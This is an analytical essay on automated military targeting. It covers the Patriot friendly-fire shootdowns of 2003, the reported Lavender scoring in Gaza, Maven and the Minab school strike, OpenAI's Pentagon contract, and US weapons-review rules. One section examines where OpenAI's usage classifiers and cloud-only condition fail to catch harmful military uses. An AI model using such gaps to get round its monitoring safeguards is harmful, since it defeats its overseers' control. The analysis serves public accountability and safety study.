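Shortly before three in the morning on 23 March 2003, a Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles fired on a British Tornado returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry, reports that the crew's screen showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, heading straight for them. The battery queried the track by IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio signal to which friendly aircraft reply automatically, and got no answer. The rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence.

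| What the battery checked | Result | The facts |
|---|---|---|
| Flight profile | Matched an anti-radiation missile | A Tornado was starting its descent to land |
| Reply to the encrypted IFF signal | None | The Tornado's IFF had a fault that its crew didn't know about |
| Reply to the unencrypted IFF signal | No check, because the battery had not loaded the codes | All coalition aircraft used this signal |
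| Rules of engagement | Self-defence permitted | Nothing was attacking the battery |

The Patriot classified the Tornado as a missile because of how it descended and because it did not reply, and nothing in the summary suggests that the radar measured its path wrongly. The Patriot's rule was therefore a label rule, like the target-type rule on the example aircraft, although hand-written criteria rather than a network produced the label. Those criteria were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the British board of inquiry considered them much too broad for the known threat from Iraq. But a battery with criteria that cover only the missiles it expects will not defend itself against an unexpected one.

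The software also treated the lack of an IFF reply as evidence of hostility, although a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder does not reply either. The board thought the most likely cause of the Tornado's silence was a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not display. The ground crew's check before engine start had found nothing wrong, but the board had no firm evidence that the Tornado answered any IFF query during its mission. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, found that the encrypted IFF signal had performed very badly in the war, as it had in many training exercises.

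A person approved the shot, but the approval added almost no independent evidence. The crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

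The official accounts agree that the crew followed the rules. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within existing procedures. CENTCOM blamed the failed transponder for the misidentification. The British board listed eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria and the rules of engagement themselves. A reliable transponder would have saved this aircraft, but a crew following the same rule could still fire on the next aircraft without a working one.

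The second loss is less clear-cut. On 2 April 2003, two Patriot batteries misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as an Iraqi missile, and its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed. Soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, according to *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a news report on the military inquiry. The published summary did not identify those procedures or explain why the batteries misidentified the jet. It was released more than 20 months after the shootdown because the head of CENTCOM had asked for a review of the findings, according to *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004).

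The conditions of the war made such errors likely. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties among some 60 Patriot units, while only nine ballistic missiles threatened areas the Patriots were defending. The Defense Science Board estimated that the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Two losses in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, but US units fired on only 11 occasions, so 18 percent of their engagements hit their own side. As with the rare rocket launchers in the valley, a low error rate produced a high share of wrong targets because nearly everything in the sky was friendly.

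*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a US Army Research Laboratory study, shows that the Army had warning from earlier operational tests that the Patriot's software sometimes misclassified what it tracked. Developers did not fully fix the problem, and operators' training never covered it. Over 25 years, engineers had automated more of the system, and crews had gradually changed from operators into supervisors without being trained to supervise. The Army's board of inquiry called the Patriot too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard.

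Hawley and the Defense Science Board both recommended giving operators more control. The Board also called for safe return corridors, which are a measured rule. If batteries hold fire at anything inside a corridor, the rule protects a silent aircraft there however the software classifies it. An enemy missile flying down the corridor would also be protected, so corridors suit a war with 41,000 friendly sorties and nine enemy missiles much better than one with heavy missile attacks.

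More recently, on 1 March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members survived. CENTCOM did not identify the weapon or the cause in its announcement, so it is unknown whether a classification rule failed again.

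### Lavender's scores and the limits around them

Lavender, an Israeli system for recommending people as targets, reportedly relied on training where the Patriot relied on hand-written criteria. The main account is Yuval Abraham's 2024 article *'Lavender'* in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972. It relies on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza and spoke anonymously.

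According to these officers, Lavender used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents to rate each person from 1 to 100 on how likely he was to be a militant. It had learned from data on people the military already considered operatives. At its peak, it marked about 37,000 people. A separate tracking program then alerted the military when a marked man entered his home, and aircraft often bombed him there.

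| Part of the process, as the officers described it | Who or what decided |
|---|---|
| Which people served as examples of militants | Developers, before the war |
| Each person's rating | The learned model |
| The minimum rating for the list | Commanders, who moved it |
| Whether the person on the list was a man | An officer, in about 20 seconds |
| Whether he was at home | Tracking software |
| How many civilians a strike might kill | Commanders, by rank of target |
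| How many civilians were in the house | An estimate, largely automated |

The minimum rating was an explicit setting, but it controlled only how many people the model put on the list. The officers said it had no fixed value and that the number of targets depended on where commanders set it. A rating did not show what the person had done. Its meaning also depended on the training examples. An officer who had worked with the developers said that they used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. Raising the minimum rating cannot fix this, because a model trained this way may give a rescue worker a high rating.

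The reported error rate was about 10 percent, based on a random sample of several hundred names that officers checked by hand for affiliation with Hamas. They then received approval to rely on the list. If the sample had 300 names, the 95 percent confidence interval for the error rate would run from about 7 to 14 percent. On a list of 37,000 people, a 10 percent error rate means 3,700 were wrongly listed. The 10 percent figure holds only for the threshold in use when officers drew the sample. When commanders lowered the threshold, they added people the model had rated less likely to be militants, so the error rate probably rose.

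At twenty seconds each, checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours. The officers said they spent the time mainly confirming that the target was male, since the military did not expect women to be militants. This check can catch a phone that has passed from a man to his wife, but not a man whom the model has wrongly marked.

The casualty limits were the most explicit rule. In the early weeks, the officers said, the military permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant and on some occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. Such limits resemble the harm table in Arkin's ethical governor. Software can enforce a numerical limit, but it needs a count of the people in the house. By the officers' account, a program started from the number of residents before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly fled. A house with 28 civilian residents in a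 half-evacuated district would count as 14 and pass a limit of 15, even if all 28 had stayed. If the man marked as a target was not a militant, the limit was meaningless, since there was no military advantage to weigh against any deaths.

The Israeli military disputes much of this. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether somebody is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must examine each target independently and assess the expected harm case by case. In both accounts a person is involved between the listing of a target and the strike, so the accounts disagree mainly about what that person did. Logs of ratings, review times and approvals could settle the matter, but the military has not published them. The officers' figures are detailed and consistent with each other, which makes them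 more credible, but they are the recollections of six people whom nobody outside the magazine can question.

### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States relies on a broader system, the Maven Smart System, which Palantir Technologies built for the Pentagon. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) describes it as software that combines satellite imagery, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, classifies targets and recommends weapons. Maven also uses Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, to rank targets by importance and draft legal justifications for strikes. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, and Maven had generated hundreds of the coordinates.

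U.S. forces hit the school in Minab that day, along with other places. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), which includes an account from unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation, reports more than 150 deaths, at least 123 of them children. Early reports gave a toll of at least 168.

These officials trace the error to a database entry from years earlier, in which the military had classified the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By 2017, new walls and entrances separated the school from the base, and a 2018 satellite image showed a football pitch and play markings. One analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The old classification was entered into Maven with the other candidates, and Maven recommended the site as a target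 for the first day.

| Question | What the public evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Did a learned model mistake the school for a base? | Nothing suggests this. The label came from an old entry in a database |
| Did a learned model help choose the school? | Possibly. Maven recommended the site, but no account shows what part a model played in that recommendation |
| Did staff expect the software to catch errors? | Some did, according to officials in the inquiry |
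| Was that the software's job? | Palantir says it was not |
| Did a person approve the strike? | CENTCOM's commander says that people make the final decisions, but nobody has explained how anyone checked this target |

The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* also notes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system decided on its own to attack a school. Former officials initially blamed people and not AI. The account from inside the inquiry is consistent with that view but complicates it, because it describes people who trusted software to do a check it was not doing. Some CENTCOM staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and the officials could not explain why. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it.

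Maven cut the work on a target list from hours to minutes, and people who might have noticed the error had less chance to do so. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90 percent, and CENTCOM's team had fallen from ten people to one. None of these teams reviewed the site. Such reviews had been routine in recent years but were not mandatory, and the officials do not know whether one would have caught the mistake.

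A simple rule might have helped by refusing any target whose classification was more than, say, 90 days old unless somebody had compared it with a recent image. Software can calculate that age from the date of the entry. The rule would work only if analysts actually looked at the image before renewing the date, which is harder to ensure when they have a thousand targets to prepare. According to a person familiar with the matter, Palantir has since added software to Maven that rechecks the underlying intelligence and flags inconsistencies, and it has already caught some. Nobody has published how many errors it misses.

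Maven's image recognition probably played no part in the Minab strike, but it may have affected others. Military Times, citing Defense Department data, reports that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60 percent of the time. That figure is hard to apply to a particular strike without knowing which types of object, weather conditions and sensors it covers. It is also unknown how many of the first day's targets depended on image recognition and how many came, like the school, from records that people had compiled.

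UN investigators concluded in September 2026 that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. The Pentagon has not released its own report. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that officials intended to withhold it at least until after the congressional elections, although investigators had nearly finished it months earlier. Both houses of Congress were considering provisions to force its release. Until the report is released, the account of how staff used Maven depends on unnamed officials who said they could share only part of what they knew.

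### OpenAI's filters and contract

Language-model companies have tried to set limits of their own on military use. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, the day before the war with Iran began. In OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company names three uses it will not allow: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. Four measures are meant to uphold these limits:

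- The department can use the models only through the cloud, so none of them runs on a drone or other device in the field.
- OpenAI runs its own set of safeguards, including classifiers that check how the department uses the models, and can update them.
- OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work with the department.
- The contract restricts some uses, and OpenAI can terminate it if the government breaks the terms.

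A classifier on a cloud service can check what users send to the model and what the model returns. It could plausibly flag a request to steer a drone onto a truck. It would have more trouble with a request to rank forty sites by military value, because the text is the same whether an officer will study the ranking for a day or approve it in ten seconds. It also cannot track an answer after it leaves the service. If another program copies the model's summary of drone footage into a weapon's target list, the classifier has processed only the summary. If a request described a school in Minab as a naval facility, the classifier could not have detected the error.

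OpenAI controls these filters, whereas the commander sets the limits on the example aircraft. OpenAI's control protects against a commander who wants to remove a limit. However, an update to the classifiers can change which requests the system refuses, so the department might find during an operation that a function it tested no longer works. The classifiers are presumably learned models, and guards of that kind let some forbidden actions through in the tests on civilian agents. OpenAI's post gives no error rates for its classifiers.

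The cloud-only condition is a stronger limit because it does not depend on a classifier's output. OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device, so its models cannot power them. This is reasonable for a small drone whose radio link the enemy is jamming, but less convincing for a weapon with a reliable link, such as a gun defending a base, which could receive its orders from a distant computer. The condition does not restrict target recommendation, since Maven can contribute to a thousand strikes in a day without running on the missiles.

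OpenAI's contract is narrower than its stated limit, which is that nobody may use its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The published clause forbids the department to use the system to "independently direct" them "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so it doesn't forbid the use where no law or policy requires such control. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so later changes cannot loosen the limits. But in the published text, only the sentence on testing gives the date of a weapons directive, and the sentence on human control gives no date. Amendments on 2 March added restrictions on domestic surveillance but did not change the weapons clause.

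Anthropic had refused a similar deal. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a statement that frontier models were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI says Anthropic had the same limits on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, but did not believe the contracts it had seen from the department would uphold them. The government responded by moving to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which OpenAI says it opposed. OpenAI maintains that its contract gives better guarantees than Anthropic's earlier one, mainly because of the cloud-only condition and OpenAI's control over the safeguards.

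Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about whether wording that permits all lawful uses can enforce a limit. The text supports Anthropic's view that it can't, because "all lawful purposes" leaves the limit to whoever writes department policy. OpenAI's technical measures respond to the same weakness, but outsiders have only the company's description of them. Neither company's limit on autonomous weapons covers the use of Claude in Maven that Military Times reported, in which people approve the targets that the software ranks.

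### Directive 3000.09 and the evidence that systems meet it

The most relevant department policy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon much as the ICRC does. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each strike, so OpenAI's clause on human control may have little effect.

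The directive requires developers to verify and test hardware and software under realistic conditions, including against opponents who adapt. The weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for further instructions. An interlock can enforce these limits because time and area can be measured. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, and a system needs a new review if its algorithms, missions or targets change substantially. The directive exempts some defensive systems that people supervise, and a deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent need.

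The 2023 version apparently still applied in mid-2026. OpenAI's contract cites it, and *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued in July for updating that version's definitions because nobody could agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon. The definition matters because software that only recommends targets is not itself a weapon, so the senior review would not normally apply to a system like Maven. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September said human approval may not be enough to keep targeting decisions under human control.

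A written requirement does not show that any weapon meets it, and the public seldom sees test results. In October 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a rare review of Pentagon AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the GAO surveyed officials on 10 of the more than 300 projects, including tools that identify targets automatically. The GAO compared the projects with six principles for responsible AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2021.

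Six of the ten officials said that their teams had identified risks in using the projects in operations. Four said that the requirements for their projects did not align with the principles. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the systems continuously after deployment. The last answer is the most relevant to learned models because only monitoring in use can show that a detector's error rates have changed since testing. The Pentagon office that teaches staff about the principles had filled three of its ten posts by February and was unlikely to hire more.

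The survey was small, and requirements may still change for the projects that were at an early stage. Most teams had taken at least first steps to follow the principles. The principles come from a memo, which the review's director, Alissa Czyz, distinguished from a binding department instruction. The survey therefore cannot establish whether weapons comply with Directive 3000.09, which is binding, but it shows that officials responsible for AI projects sometimes do not know how anyone will check those projects.

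### Faster weapons reviews

Before armed forces field a weapon, lawyers review whether its use is lawful, and safety engineers review whether it is safe to handle and fire. The Pentagon has begun to speed up both reviews for weapons that shoot down or disable drones. *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a department announcement reprinted by the St Kitts Nevis Observer, says that lawyers should generally finish within 10 days of receiving the information they need. Approval authorities must treat delay as an operational risk and draw on earlier test data for comparable decisions. They may also grant interim approvals when testing supports a low or manageable risk. Anyone who denies a request must document the reasons and send them to a joint task force. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone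 guidance*, reports that in November 2026 Hegseth reissued what appears to be the memo that set these rules.

The memo does not change the rules on when forces may use these weapons, and the case for speed is strong when drones are already attacking bases. Much of the paperwork it cuts concerns radio frequencies and network security, which have little to do with how a weapon recognises its target. Reusing test data is riskier when a learned model recognises the target. Once a safety review has covered a weapon in one set-up and for one use, the armed services will not repeat the review unless a material change brings a new risk. Moving a counter-drone gun from a desert base to one beside a civilian airport does not change its software or settings, but it changes what the sensors pick up, much as new ground did for Shaya's radar classifier. The detector will be tested there before the gun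 is switched on only if the reviewers count the new site as a material change.
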